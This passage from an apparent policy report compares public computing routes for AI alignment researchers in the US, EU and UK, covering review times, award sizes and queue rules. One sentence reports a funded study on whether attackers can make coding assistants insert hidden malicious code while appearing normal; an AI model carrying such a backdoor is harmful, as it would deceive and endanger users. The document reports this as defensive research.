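At least two reviewers read each research proposal. They consider how well it fits the focus areas, whether the team is ready to make progress soon, whether the method is feasible, and whether the project needs NAIRR's resources. They also assess the team's experience and its estimate of the computing required.

Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to submit only when they can use the machine immediately, and list a lack of experience at a similar scale among the common reasons for failure. Teams that already have GPUs can meet this demanding standard more easily. Other teams can use a start-up award to run the necessary tests.

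Exploratory teams can provide the detailed estimate required without knowing every run in advance. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) compares several sample requests. In the weakest, a team asks for 18,000 node-hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The team mentions earlier sets of experiments that each took about 1,000 or 2,000 GPU-hours but doesn't say how many more it plans, so the request could cover anywhere from 36 to 72 sets.

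Michael and Middelkoop rate one request as excellent. The team behind it had measured one training run at about 500 GPU-hours on A100s. It planned roughly 200 runs, including 40 to try different models and datasets for its first task, and divided the work between GPUs and another type of AI chip. The team committed to a number of runs and an amount of compute for each, but left open what it would try in many of them. Interpretability researchers can do the same if they know how much compute a run takes. Predicting the number of runs is harder, as the ALMAnaCH team found when its largest autoencoders failed to train reliably.

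A small error may not prevent a request from being rated excellent. Another request with that rating, for access to an OpenAI model, lists the monthly cost as $1,335, although its own prices and token counts come to $1,375.

### From a start-up award to a research award

Suppose a university team wants to train sparse autoencoders on an 8-billion-parameter model. It owns one GPU and doesn't know how long a full run will take. It requests a start-up award on 1 September, and NAIRR approves the request by 15 September. Setting up accounts takes two more weeks, so the team begins on 1 October and can continue until 31 December.

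The team fixes its software and completes a few runs, which average 140 A100 GPU-hours. It now has the evidence for a research proposal:

(96 planned runs + 30 repeat runs) × 140 GPU-hours = 17,640 GPU-hours

The 30 repeats allow for failed training runs. If the team submits this proposal in mid-November, halfway through the start-up award, it will base the estimate on only six weeks of testing. Waiting until the tests are over would improve the estimate but lengthen the gap before the team can run the experiments.

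The length of the gap depends on NAIRR's review. In May 2024 NAIRR promised decisions by the end of the month for proposals submitted by the 15th. Its FAQ later gave the end of the following month as typical, and Granted still listed that timetable in September 2026. Dahan and colleagues allow up to three months for notification, then one to three weeks to set up access. NAIRR has to match successful projects to machines after the review, which explains part of the difference.

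| Research proposal submitted | Access at the typical pace | Access at the slowest stated pace | Time without NAIRR access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November | 7 to 21 January | 22 February to 8 March | 1 to 9 weeks |
| 15 January | 7 to 21 March | 22 April to 6 May | 9 to 18 weeks |

At the slowest pace, a proposal submitted on the first day of the start-up award would still not lead to access before that award ended. France's bridging awards avoid this problem.

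An ACCESS award could fill the gap. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* advises that a team can hold both kinds of award and use them at the same time. The team in this example would benefit from requesting an Explore award in September as a reserve for the winter.

Matching projects to machines can cause another delay. A committee with a representative from every provider assigns each project, and it may give fewer hours or a different machine than the team requested. If the team tested its software on A100s and receives time on H100s, it will have to measure its run times again. If it receives time on a different kind of chip, such as the Intel processors in San Diego's Voyager machine, it may have to rewrite part of its code.

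### Once the research award begins

The team now has up to 12 months. It must send NAIRR short progress reports after one month and six months, and a final report at the end. If it runs out of hours early, it can request a supplement, but the process is similar to the original application and could take as long.

A slow project loses any unused allocation when the 12 months end. Suppose the autoencoders train badly and the team spends five months finding out why. To use all 17,640 GPU-hours, it would then have to average 2,520 a month for the remaining seven months, instead of 1,470 over the whole year. That may be impossible on a busy machine, particularly if each run depends on the one before.

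To continue without a break, the team should submit its next proposal almost four months before the award ends, which allows for the slowest review and set-up. NAIRR lets a researcher have several proposals and active projects at once, so awards can overlap. But the team would be writing the proposal in the ninth month, only a few months after it got the training to work, and might not yet know which experiments to run next.

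Even with a NAIRR award, each run on most of NAIRR's publicly funded machines also waits in the centre's own queue. Jetstream2 is an exception because it is a cloud, where researchers start a virtual machine and keep it while they work. If one of its 360 A100s is free, a researcher can read a result and start the next run without queueing again, but an idle virtual machine normally still uses up hours. Commercial clouds work similarly, and Microsoft Azure was available through NAIRR in January 2026.

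Commercial contributions are less dependable than public machines. In January 2026, contributions from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's DGX Cloud were all paused. By September, according to Granted, Nvidia was offering teams at least four DGX nodes for a month or more. Like a reservation, such a block would suit a prepared sweep better than a series of experiments that depend on each other.

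### Who has received awards

*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources by September 2026. NSF counts more than 800 research projects, up from just over 490 reported by FedScoop in September 2025. These numbers are small for a country the size of the United States. France started 1,050 AI projects through dynamic access in 2024 alone, though French awards may be smaller on average.

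These totals leave out the projects that NAIRR turned down, so the first round remains the best public evidence of how much of the demand NAIRR meets. NAIRR's time limits for decisions are targets, so they don't show how long the typical applicant waited.

Several awards have gone to work close to alignment and interpretability. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that tested whether an attacker could make coding assistants insert hidden malicious code while their output appeared normal. This resembles the backdoor research described earlier. A group from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute used NAIRR to build Hubble, an open-source tool for studying why language models memorise their training data. NAIRR also supports the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service for examining the internal computations of large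 models.

Researchers at Cornell University went well beyond preparation with their start-up award, which they used for KnotGym, a simulated environment in which AI systems try to tie and untie knots. They trained and tested several approaches, found that performance fell as the knots became more complex, and presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers could also complete a small interpretability study within a start-up award, without needing the longer proposal.

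NSF says many teams could not have done their research without the pilot, or would have found it difficult. That is plausible, since most academics have few GPUs, but NSF chose these examples to illustrate the pilot's success. They show little about how often teams lost time to reviews or queues.

### The operations centre

On 1 September 2026 NSF announced a $35 million award over five years to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the new NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). The Operations Center's staff will coordinate the organisations that supply resources, build a single national website for finding and requesting them, and provide training and support. They will also set up a forum where users can report problems.

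Researchers still apply through the pilot's existing system. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals to run the centre, sets out a timetable for changing it. NSF can revise the dates, but if it counts from the day of the announcement, they are:

| Due by | Task |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Detailed plan for the first two years |
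| March 2027 | Plan for measuring performance |
| September 2027 | New website in operation |
| September 2027 | Plan for handling allocations and user support |
| September 2028 | Transfer of the pilot's operations, where NSF approves it |

Any transfer of allocations must take at least six months after NSF approves the plan. If the centre submits its plan at the deadline, it could not complete a transfer before March 2028. Applicants in 2027 will therefore probably face a review process similar to the present one, although the pilot's staff could improve it.

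The centre may eventually shorten the time to award. A single website could spare teams from learning several systems, and better advice could reduce the number of proposals that fail over avoidable mistakes. The centre has less influence over queues, because NSF will not fund it to buy or run the main computers, or to hold competitions to choose them. NSF's suggested measures of success include the number of users, their geographic spread, and the share of papers at top AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR. They do not include waiting time, but the centre could add it to the plan due in March 2027.

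Granted argues that a shortage of GPUs was always a smaller problem for NAIRR than the difficulties facing researchers at smaller universities, who had no obvious place to apply, nobody to ask for help, and no assurance that the programme would last. The new centre addresses all three difficulties. But capacity seems to have mattered too, since NAIRR could not support every project that passed review in the first round. In January 2026 the publicly funded machines on NAIRR's list had 1,360 H100-generation GPUs, fewer than Jean Zay's latest extension alone. NAIRR also shares some of its machines with ACCESS.

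More capacity is arriving separately through Horizon, a new NSF machine in Texas. Its first part was running by July 2026 with 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026). According to Granted, selected teams can already use thousands of Horizon-class GPUs through a deep partnership. TACC's director, Dan Stanzione, expects the facility that houses Horizon to provide the large-scale computing NAIRR users will need. But NSF is building it to replace older machines and serve all of science, so NAIRR users will have to share it with other researchers.

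NSF has also awarded $9 million for the Interactive Discovery Laboratory, a three-year project (Bruch, 2026, *New NSF Interactive Discovery Laboratory Includes Team from San Diego Supercomputer Center*). It will let researchers reach several national centres and two cloud platforms through a web browser. This should make the machines easier to use, but a job submitted from a browser can still wait in a batch queue.

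## EuroHPC AI Factories: fast access and who may use it

Since April 2025, small companies in Europe have been able to get time on a public supercomputer within days of applying, while university groups that want the same machine for AI research usually wait one to three months. Both apply to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body founded in 2018 to buy supercomputers, fund research on them and give Europeans access. According to Cordova Morey's *AI Factories*, the European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members govern it.

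EuroHPC JU distributes only the EU's share of each machine. At Karolina, in the Czech Republic, that share is 35%, according to IT4Innovations' *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025*. Karolina's host centre also runs its own grant calls. Austria's AI Factory has a national route too, and national funders set its eligibility rules (Stoehr, *AIF User Journey*).

### The older routes

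EuroHPC JU has offered computing time to scientists, companies and public bodies since April 2021, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. Four of its routes predate the AI Factories and are open to all fields:

| Route | Size in node-hours | Length | Deadlines | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 200 to 2,500 | 2 to 3 months | Monthly | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Development | 800 to 4,500 | 6 to 12 months | Monthly | 2 to 3 weeks |
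| Regular | 20,000 to 1.8 million | 12 months | Twice a year | About 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | 100,000 to 3 million | 12 months | Twice a year | About 6 months |

The sizes come from the Czech National Competence Centre in HPC's *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (late 2025). Benchmark awards are for measuring how well a program runs on a machine, and Development awards are for writing, debugging and speeding up code. For both, staff check only whether the work is technically feasible. Scientific reviewers also judge Regular and Extreme Scale proposals on excellence, impact and the quality of the plan.

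The 2026 deadlines for Regular access were 30 March and 4 September, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*. A team that missed the first might have had to wait nine months, until January 2027, to start.

EuroHPC JU seems to keep fairly close to its stated times. According to the list in its *Documents*, it published its approval of a Regular round on 27 July 2026, just under four months after the March deadline, and of an Extreme Scale round on 17 November, about six and a half months after the 4 May deadline. These intervals assume that the approvals belong to those deadlines. EuroHPC JU may have made the Extreme Scale decision earlier, since it published a batch of decisions that day.

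### Four routes for AI

An AI Factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with data, training and expert support. There are now 19 of them, with 13 associated centres called Antennas, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*. In April 2025 EuroHPC JU opened three routes for companies and one for science:

| Route | Who can apply | Size | Length | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies and start-ups, especially new users | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
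| Fast Lane | Small companies and start-ups with some experience | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | About 2 weeks after a twice-monthly deadline |
| AI for Science | Universities, research institutes, public bodies, and companies in EU-funded research projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 6 months | About a month after one of six deadlines a year |

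Playground and Fast Lane accept applications on any day and process them in the order they arrive. Each award covers a single machine. Playground applicants explain in a short template why their project is relevant, and staff check that the company is eligible and the work is feasible. A panel assesses Large Scale applications for innovation and impact.

According to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, the three industrial routes are free for small AI companies and start-ups, while other firms can pay for commercial access. AI for Science is also free, mainly for publicly funded research. Recipients must acknowledge the computing time in their publications and write a final report.

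EuroHPC JU measures industrial awards in GPU-hours and scientific awards in node-hours, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Its GPU nodes have about four GPUs each on average, based on figures in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025). The smallest AI for Science award is therefore about 80,000 GPU-hours, or 16 times the size of a Playground award.

An AI for Science award lasts six months under the call now open, EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). A recipient who writes online as vantuan5644 also reports six months, in *EuroHPC Compute Grant*, for an award of 60,000 node-hours on MeluXina in Luxembourg. Slides by Pelegrin (2026) and by Cordova Morey give 12 months, but applicants should rely on the call's figure because the call sets the terms. The 12-month figure may come from an earlier EuroHPC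 JU call for AI and data-intensive applications, which gave year-long awards. Pelegrin's slides still use a similar name for the route.

### Who counts as an entry-level user

EuroHPC JU advertises Playground to small companies, start-ups and "entry level users". EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* specifies industry users and directs academics and public bodies to AI for Science. "Entry level" therefore refers to a company's experience with supercomputers, so a doctoral student who has never used one would not qualify. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, all three industrial routes are open only to applicants from industry.

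Eligibility depends more on the applicant's employer than on the experiment. A start-up that sells interpretability tools could train sparse autoencoders through Fast Lane, but a university team could not use it for the same runs. Companies have more options, because those in EU-funded research projects can also apply to AI for Science.

The preference for companies began as industrial policy. In June 2024 the Council of the EU amended the Joint Undertaking's founding regulation to create "a EuroHPC initiative for start-ups", a phrase from the amendment's title as quoted in EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 02/2024*. EU Reporter's *Digital technology* reports that during the negotiations the Council asked EuroHPC JU's governing board to set special access conditions, including dedicated access for start-ups and small companies. Cordova Morey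 writes that the resulting routes are meant to "prioritise AI innovators", meaning start-ups, growing companies and other small firms, with as little paperwork as possible.

The regulation does not seem to require a slower route for academics. The Council of the EU says the regulation gives both public and private users access to AI Factories, and EU Reporter notes that the Council wanted fair access for more users of both kinds. The separate scientific route comes from EuroHPC JU's access policy.

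There are good reasons to give companies a fast route. Academics could already use the older EuroHPC routes and their national machines, while a start-up may have no experience of writing scientific proposals and little money to survive a long review. Scientific peer review is also a poor way to judge a commercial product. But these reasons don't explain why a university group that needs 5,000 GPU-hours should have to use a different route, since staff could check its application for technical feasibility just as quickly.

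A better argument for excluding academics is that they might fill the fast routes, since French AI researchers use Jean Zay's year-round route heavily. But the *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) already reserves up to 30% of EuroHPC JU's access time for industrial innovation and up to 25% for AI for Science. EuroHPC JU could let academics apply through a fast route and protect the companies' share by counting their hours against the scientific share.

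The preference may extend to the next generation of machines. The EU plans AI Gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors, according to Pelegrin. In a document on the rules for them, the Council of the EU describes the beneficiaries of access time as "essentially start-ups and SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises).

### The same request from a university and a start-up

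For example, a university interpretability group and a start-up might each need 20,000 GPU-hours, or 5,000 node-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node, and both be ready to apply on Monday 2 November 2026.

The start-up uses Fast Lane and should have an answer by Friday. The university group has a harder choice because an AI for Science award would be at least four times as large as it needs, while the largest Development award would be 10% too small.

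| | Start-up: Fast Lane | University: AI for Science | University: Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next deadline | None | 11 December | 1 December |
| Decision or access, at the stated pace | By 6 November | By 11 January 2027 | By 22 December |
| GPU-hours | 20,000 | At least 80,000 | At most 18,000 |
| Length of award | Up to 3 months | 6 months | Up to 12 months |
| Review | Technical check | Technical check and peer review | Technical check |

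The group has just missed the AI for Science deadline of 30 October. If it had applied then, it could have expected access by the end of November. Deadlines in 2026 were up to nine weeks apart, so the wait for access by this route ranges from about one to three months. By 11 January, the start-up would be more than two-thirds of the way through a three-month award.

To win 80,000 GPU-hours, the university group would have to justify four times as much work as it had planned and keep about 18 GPUs busy day and night for six months. At the pace of the earlier three-month example, with one experiment at a time and a 15-minute wait for each, six months of work would use less than 8% of the smallest AI for Science award. The minimum suits a large, prepared programme of training runs, but it makes little sense for a few people who want to decide each run after seeing the results of the last one.

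Asking for less through Development access looks better. The 96-run sparse autoencoder sweep described earlier would fit within 18,000 GPU-hours. But EuroHPC JU fixes the size of these awards, and the group might not be offered the maximum. Development access is also meant for preparing code, so staff might decide a full set of experiments belongs elsewhere. Benchmark awards, at up to 10,000 GPU-hours, are the nearest academic equivalent to Playground in size, but they are for performance tests.

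According to EuroHPC JU, applications from EU-funded research projects have priority and pass without further evaluation under the 2025 access policy. But the current AI for Science call describes a technical and expert review of all proposals, so a group with an EU grant should check whether the exemption still applies. A French group could instead apply to Jean Zay, whose dynamic awards are large enough for the whole request.

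Fast Lane's three-month limit is a disadvantage for exploratory work. To use 20,000 GPU-hours in that time, the start-up must keep an average of about nine GPUs busy around the clock. A university group with 18,000 GPU-hours for a year would need to average only two. If a training failure took two months to fix, the start-up would lose most of its award, while the university group would still have ten months left. For some projects, a year of access starting in late December would be worth more than three months starting in November.

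In October 2026 the RAISE programme (Resource for AI Science in Europe) launched a website that brings together information on computing power, data and expertise, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026). The website may make it easier for scientists to learn which access routes exist, but it doesn't change who can use Playground or Fast Lane.

### Take-up and demand

From December 2021 to autumn 2025, EuroHPC JU awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, according to Wood. That is an average of about 62,000 per project. The total covers every route and includes nodes without GPUs, so it is weak evidence of who has used the AI routes since they opened.

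Most evidence on those routes comes from individual awards and EuroHPC JU's own descriptions. EuroHPC JU (2025) says it offers small companies access "in a few days", which matches the targets but is not a measured waiting time. It also reports that four start-ups won €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on the LUMI and Leonardo machines through the AI Grand Challenge. That competition began in 2023, before the new routes existed, so it shows that start-ups wanted large amounts of computing but not how well the routes work.

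Academics do use the AI Factories. The MeluXina award of 60,000 node-hours (about 240,000 GPU-hours) came through AI for Science. The recipient estimated its value at about $300,000 at commercial prices, and it provided 12 times the GPU-hours requested in the example above. In November 2026, EuroHPC JU held a webinar on its AI calls for small companies and academics. One of the two projects it chose as success stories was a University of Oxford researcher's work on atmospheric models (EuroHPC JU, *User Forum Webinar*, 2026).

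There seems to be no public audit of the AI routes so far, nor any published complaint from academic users about the eligibility rules to which EuroHPC JU has replied. The absence of complaints is weak evidence of satisfaction, because the routes are under two years old and ineligible researchers may go elsewhere.

In both the Playground and AI for Science calls, EuroHPC warns that parts of some machines may be unavailable because of high demand, and advises applicants to choose another. Leonardo and MeluXina were both closed to AI for Science applicants for this reason at one point, according to an official notice reproduced in Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*.

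A team that switches machines may have to adapt its software and repeat its timing tests, like a NAIRR team given different hardware. Leonardo and MeluXina have Nvidia A100 GPUs, while LUMI has AMD GPUs.

New machines should ease the shortage. EuroHPC JU plans 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade, which Cordova Morey expects to increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold. Some are still far from ready. EuroHPC JU announced only on 31 August 2026 that it had approved a supplier for LUMI-AI, the planned AI machine in Finland.

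### Fast approval and the batch queue

EuroHPC JU promises Playground users access within two working days, but its *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises only approval within four, so setting up accounts may take longer. Neither target includes the time a company's jobs then spend waiting for free nodes.

Public sources give no typical queue times for AI Factory users, but these could affect how many variants the start-up has to submit at once. If its runs are like those in the earlier three-month example, it would have to submit about 20 variants every evening to use all 20,000 GPU-hours with a 12-hour wait, but only six or seven in each of three daily rounds with a 15-minute wait.

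A short queue could make up for a late start. Suppose the start-up faced the 12-hour wait, while the university group received its award on 11 January on a machine with a 15-minute wait. The start-up would complete 63 rounds of experiments in its three months. The university group would complete its 63rd round on 8 February, after 21 working days, with five months of its award left.

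## The United Kingdom: the AI Research Resource and compute reserved for alignment research

University researchers in the United Kingdom can apply at any time for 10,000 GPU-hours on a supercomputer in the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of national machines that the government offers free to researchers, small companies and public bodies. Successful applicants can expect to start about a month later. Alignment researchers have also had a dedicated fund, run by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), that combines cloud credits with grants.

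In March 2023 the government's Future of Compute review concluded that AI researchers had too few modern GPUs on public machines, and called for a national resource dedicated to AI. According to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026), the government put £250 million into the first stage. This stage centred on Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel GPUs.

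UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that handles most applications, stopped offering Dawn on 15 October 2026 and now offers Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine built with AMD. Teams that prepared their software for Dawn's Intel chips will probably have to adapt it.

### Routes in 2026

| Route | Who could apply | Size | Length | Applications | Time to access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
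| Gateway | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Open, with awards every two weeks | About a month |
| Rapid Access | UK businesses, up to medium size | 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Open, with weekly reviews | At most 2 weeks |
| Innovator | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours | 6 months | Closed 16 January | 1 to 2 months after the deadline |
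| AI Open Access | UK researchers, with academic projects led by a lecturer or equivalent | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | 6 or 12 months | Closed 17 July | At least 5 weeks after the deadline |
| Cloud pilot | UK businesses, up to medium size | Up to £400,000 in cloud credits | Not stated in the call | 17 to 24 July | During August |

Gateway is the obvious route for a small university team. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a staff member gives each application a light review, then places it in one of three tiers. Applications in the top tier receive hours first. If there are too few hours for all of them, a partly random draw decides which succeed, with priority for people who have not used AIRR before. A good proposal can therefore fail by chance, and the team would have to apply again.

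UKRI's examples of suitable research include algorithms that resist attacks and explain their decisions clearly, so an interpretability project should qualify. Reviewers also ask how each project supports the government's industrial strategy or other policy priorities. An alignment team has to explain this even if its research question has no obvious link to an industry.

The project leader needs an employment contract that outlasts the project, and each team member needs an e-mail address from an organisation. These rules exclude researchers with no affiliation and probably prevent many doctoral students from leading a project. Academic organisations pay nothing, but a small non-profit or company running a feasibility study must cover at least 30% of the project's total cost, which includes the value of the computing.

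Businesses can get twice as many hours in half the time through Rapid Access, according to UKRI's page on that route. Europe's AI Factories also favour companies, but the gap is smaller in Britain because academics have a quick route too.

A team must keep between four and five GPUs busy around the clock to use 10,000 GPU-hours in three months. UKRI does not let teams postpone the start once it makes an award, and it grants extensions only in exceptional circumstances. A team that has used more than 90% of its hours before its award period ends can ask once for another 50%.

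### When 10,000 hours are not enough

*AI Research Resource*, the government's overview of the programme, now lists only two application routes, Gateway and Rapid Access. A university group that needs 20,000 GPU-hours can wait for another call or divide its work into separate Gateway applications. UKRI does not limit how many applications one researcher can submit, but each project must stand alone, which is difficult if every experiment depends on the last.

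The Innovator route would have suited such a group's next project. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* offered at least 50,000 GPU-hours over six months. UKRI expected applicants to have used a Gateway award first. If they had not, it treated the first month as a trial and withheld the full award until they showed that the work was feasible.

Its successor, the *AI open access call* of 2026, offered about 8 million GPU-hours, roughly a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year of continuous operation. Its six priority areas were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. Alignment was not a priority area, although AI for scientific discovery included new algorithms and software tools.

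Each applicant reviewed up to five other proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline had their own proposal rejected. This spreads the work of reviewing and can shorten the process. But an alignment proposal might go to specialists in fusion or medicine, who could more easily judge whether the plan was clear than whether the experiment would reveal anything about deception. The government also reserved the right to pause projects when the machine was needed for urgent national work.

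The *Cloud access call* (2026) gave businesses another option in July, offering credits to about 20 projects, with a ballot if demand was too high. Some start-ups also receive compute through Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund.

Salmon describes an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which found that 43 universities had run 414 projects on AIRR. Capacity was sufficient during the period it studied, but the consultants saw early signs of a shortage as Sovereign AI and other schemes allocated more computing time. Most users surveyed said the benefits of AIRR outweighed the effort of getting access, though people whose applications failed would probably have been less positive. The government plans to expand AIRR to at least 20 times its early-2025 capacity by 2030.

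### Short, interactive and long jobs on Isambard-AI

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs Isambard-AI. Most of the machine is in a single general queue of 1,320 nodes with four GPUs each. According to BriCS's *Job scheduling*, jobs of any size in this queue can run for up to 24 hours. The ten-hour fine-tuning run that needed six jobs in Frontier's ordinary queue would need one on Isambard-AI.

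Each user can have up to 256 jobs running and 512 in total, including those waiting. The scheduler immediately rejects any jobs over the limit instead of queueing them. These limits leave plenty of room for a parameter sweep, and a researcher could submit all 96 of the sparse autoencoder runs described earlier at the same time.

Small experiments use little of a project's allocation because BriCS deducts only for the fraction of a node that a job uses. Running one GPU for an hour uses a quarter of a node-hour. But a job cannot start unless the project has enough node-hours left for all the time requested. With 40 node-hours left, a two-node job with a 24-hour limit would not start, because it requests 48 node-hours, even if the program needed only two hours. The project loses any node-hours left when it ends.

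BriCS keeps a small pool of nodes, called the interactive reservation, for work that a long wait would disrupt. It suggests using the pool for debugging, experimentation and exploratory analysis. A user can run one job there at a time, on up to four nodes for up to eight hours, and have one more waiting. Each hour uses 50% more of the compute allocation than an hour in the main queue.

That premium is manageable for the researcher in the earlier three-month example, who does three two-hour runs a day on eight GPUs and studies each result for half an hour. The researcher could submit each run separately, or hold two nodes for seven hours and do all three in one session.

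| Method | Waits per day | GPU-hours charged per day | GPU-hours over 63 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three jobs in the main queue | 3 | 48 | 3,024 |
| Three interactive jobs | 3 | 72 | 4,536 |
| One seven-hour interactive job | 1 | 84 | 5,292 |

The single session leaves the GPUs idle for an hour a day but removes two of the three waits. Even with the idle time, three months of work would use little more than half of a Gateway award. A small team in Britain could therefore get both a quick award and a short experiment loop, depending on demand for the interactive nodes. BriCS does not state how many of these nodes there are, monitors their use, and forbids large volumes of batch work on them. It might object to someone who occupied two nodes every day for three months.

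Runs longer than 24 hours have to continue in a new job, so the four-day Pythia run described earlier would take at least four jobs. BriCS argues that longer jobs would tie up nodes, leave the scheduler less room for backfill and lengthen the queue for everyone. The limit also lets staff install security updates without interrupting jobs.

*Job scheduling* gives no typical waiting times for the main queue. The rules favour small jobs more than Frontier's do, but they don't indicate whether a small job starts in minutes or the next day.

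### How the Alignment Project combines computing with a grant

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropic funders. The total had reached £27 million by the time AISI announced the first 60 grants, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 teams had applied.

AIRR awards provide no money, whereas an Alignment Project grant can pay for salaries as well as computing. Most grants were between £50,000 and £1 million. Applicants described the computing they needed in their proposals, and AISI put together a package of cash, cloud credits and expert advice for each successful project (AISI, *How to apply*).

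Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered up to £5 million in credits at the launch. Divided equally among 60 projects, the full amount would be about £83,000 each. At an assumed £3 per GPU-hour, that would buy around 28,000 GPU-hours, nearly as many as three Gateway awards. Actual shares probably varied a lot, because the grants also cover fields such as economics and mathematics, where some teams need little computing.

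AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* also allowed teams to budget cash for cloud computing. Credits help small organisations because AISI normally pays cash grants monthly in arrears, so a team without credits might have to pay a large cloud bill before it received the money.

Most projects could last six to 24 months, with one year as the default. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended only four to six months for projects that AISI funded directly, which is little more time than a Gateway award allows.

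The first round closed on 10 September 2025, and AISI planned to announce decisions between 5 and 19 November, eight to ten weeks later. Shortlisted teams spent four of those weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor from AISI. A separate panel then assessed the full applications, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

AISI had expected to open a second round in summer 2026. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Its Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered grants of up to £200,000 for AI safety and security, and in some cases computing (AISI, *Grants*).

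The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, set up its own GPU cluster and gave safety researchers free access to it. Users of such a cluster still share a limited number of GPUs, but they compete for them only with other safety projects.

### Reserved computing and a general route

| | Gateway | AI Open Access | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from application or deadline | About a month to access | At least 5 weeks to access | 8 to 10 weeks to a decision, as planned |
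| Reviewers | UKRI and government staff | Other applicants | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |
| Computing | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | Set for each project |
| Money for salaries | No | No | Yes |
| Priorities | Government policy | Six areas of science and technology | Alignment and control |

The Alignment Project was slower than either national route, but its awards were larger. A Gateway reviewer decides on three months of computing, while AISI's reviewers might commit £1 million. A team that already has funding for salaries and needs only GPUs would do better with Gateway.

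Reserved funding more clearly improves the quality of review. Specialist reviewers can recognise a promising alignment experiment even if it has no evident benefit for industry or medicine. They may also understand why a team cannot list its later runs in advance. AISI's four weeks of advice could help newcomers to the field, whose first proposals might fail in a general competition.

The national machines provide far more compute than the AWS credits. At £3 per GPU-hour, all £5 million of the credits would buy about 1.7 million GPU-hours, less than 4% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. The largest possible AI Open Access award provided nearly as many GPU-hours as all the credits combined. An alignment team that wanted to pretrain large models would almost certainly need to use a general allocation route.

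Funders' priorities affect both kinds of support. AIRR applicants must tie their work to government policy, which can change, as the NAIRR pilot's focus areas did. The Alignment Project reserves its support for alignment research but depends partly on AI companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also funders. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, so a company could decline to support work that might embarrass it, though another funder in the coalition could still support that work.

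### Does reservation waste GPUs?

The main practical objection to reserved hardware is that it divides a scarce supply into smaller pools. The many-server formula from the first section gives a rough idea of the effect on waiting times. Suppose a machine can run 100 jobs at once, each job lasts four hours on average, and the machine is 90% busy. The average wait is then at most 4 / (100 × 0.1) = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. If safety researchers had a separate machine a tenth of the size and kept it equally busy, the upper bound on the average wait would be four hours.

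The smaller machine would also handle uneven demand badly. Before a conference deadline, every safety team might want GPUs in the same week, while nodes on the larger machine stood idle. At quiet times, the reserved GPUs would sit unused.

A reserved machine can still offer short waits if its owner accepts lower use. At 50% use, the ceiling on the average wait in this example falls from four hours to 48 minutes, and the average itself would be a couple of minutes because a new job would rarely find every server busy. Safety researchers would benefit, but half the GPU time would go unused. That may be worthwhile if faster alignment research is valuable enough, though it is harder to defend when other scientists are waiting for the same kind of hardware.

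This objection does not apply to cloud credits in the same way. AWS serves many customers from a shared pool of machines, so the Alignment Project did not have to set aside particular GPUs. Its teams have a spending limit and pay commercial prices.

AIRR could also reserve compute hours for alignment without reserving nodes. The AI Open Access call already gave each of its review pools a separate share of the budget. An alignment pool with specialist reviewers could work the same way, with its jobs running in Isambard-AI's general queue. This would protect alignment research from competing priorities without dividing the hardware. It would not shorten the queue, so teams with short experiments would still need something like the interactive reservation.

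## Interactive supercomputing: scheduling for immediate starts

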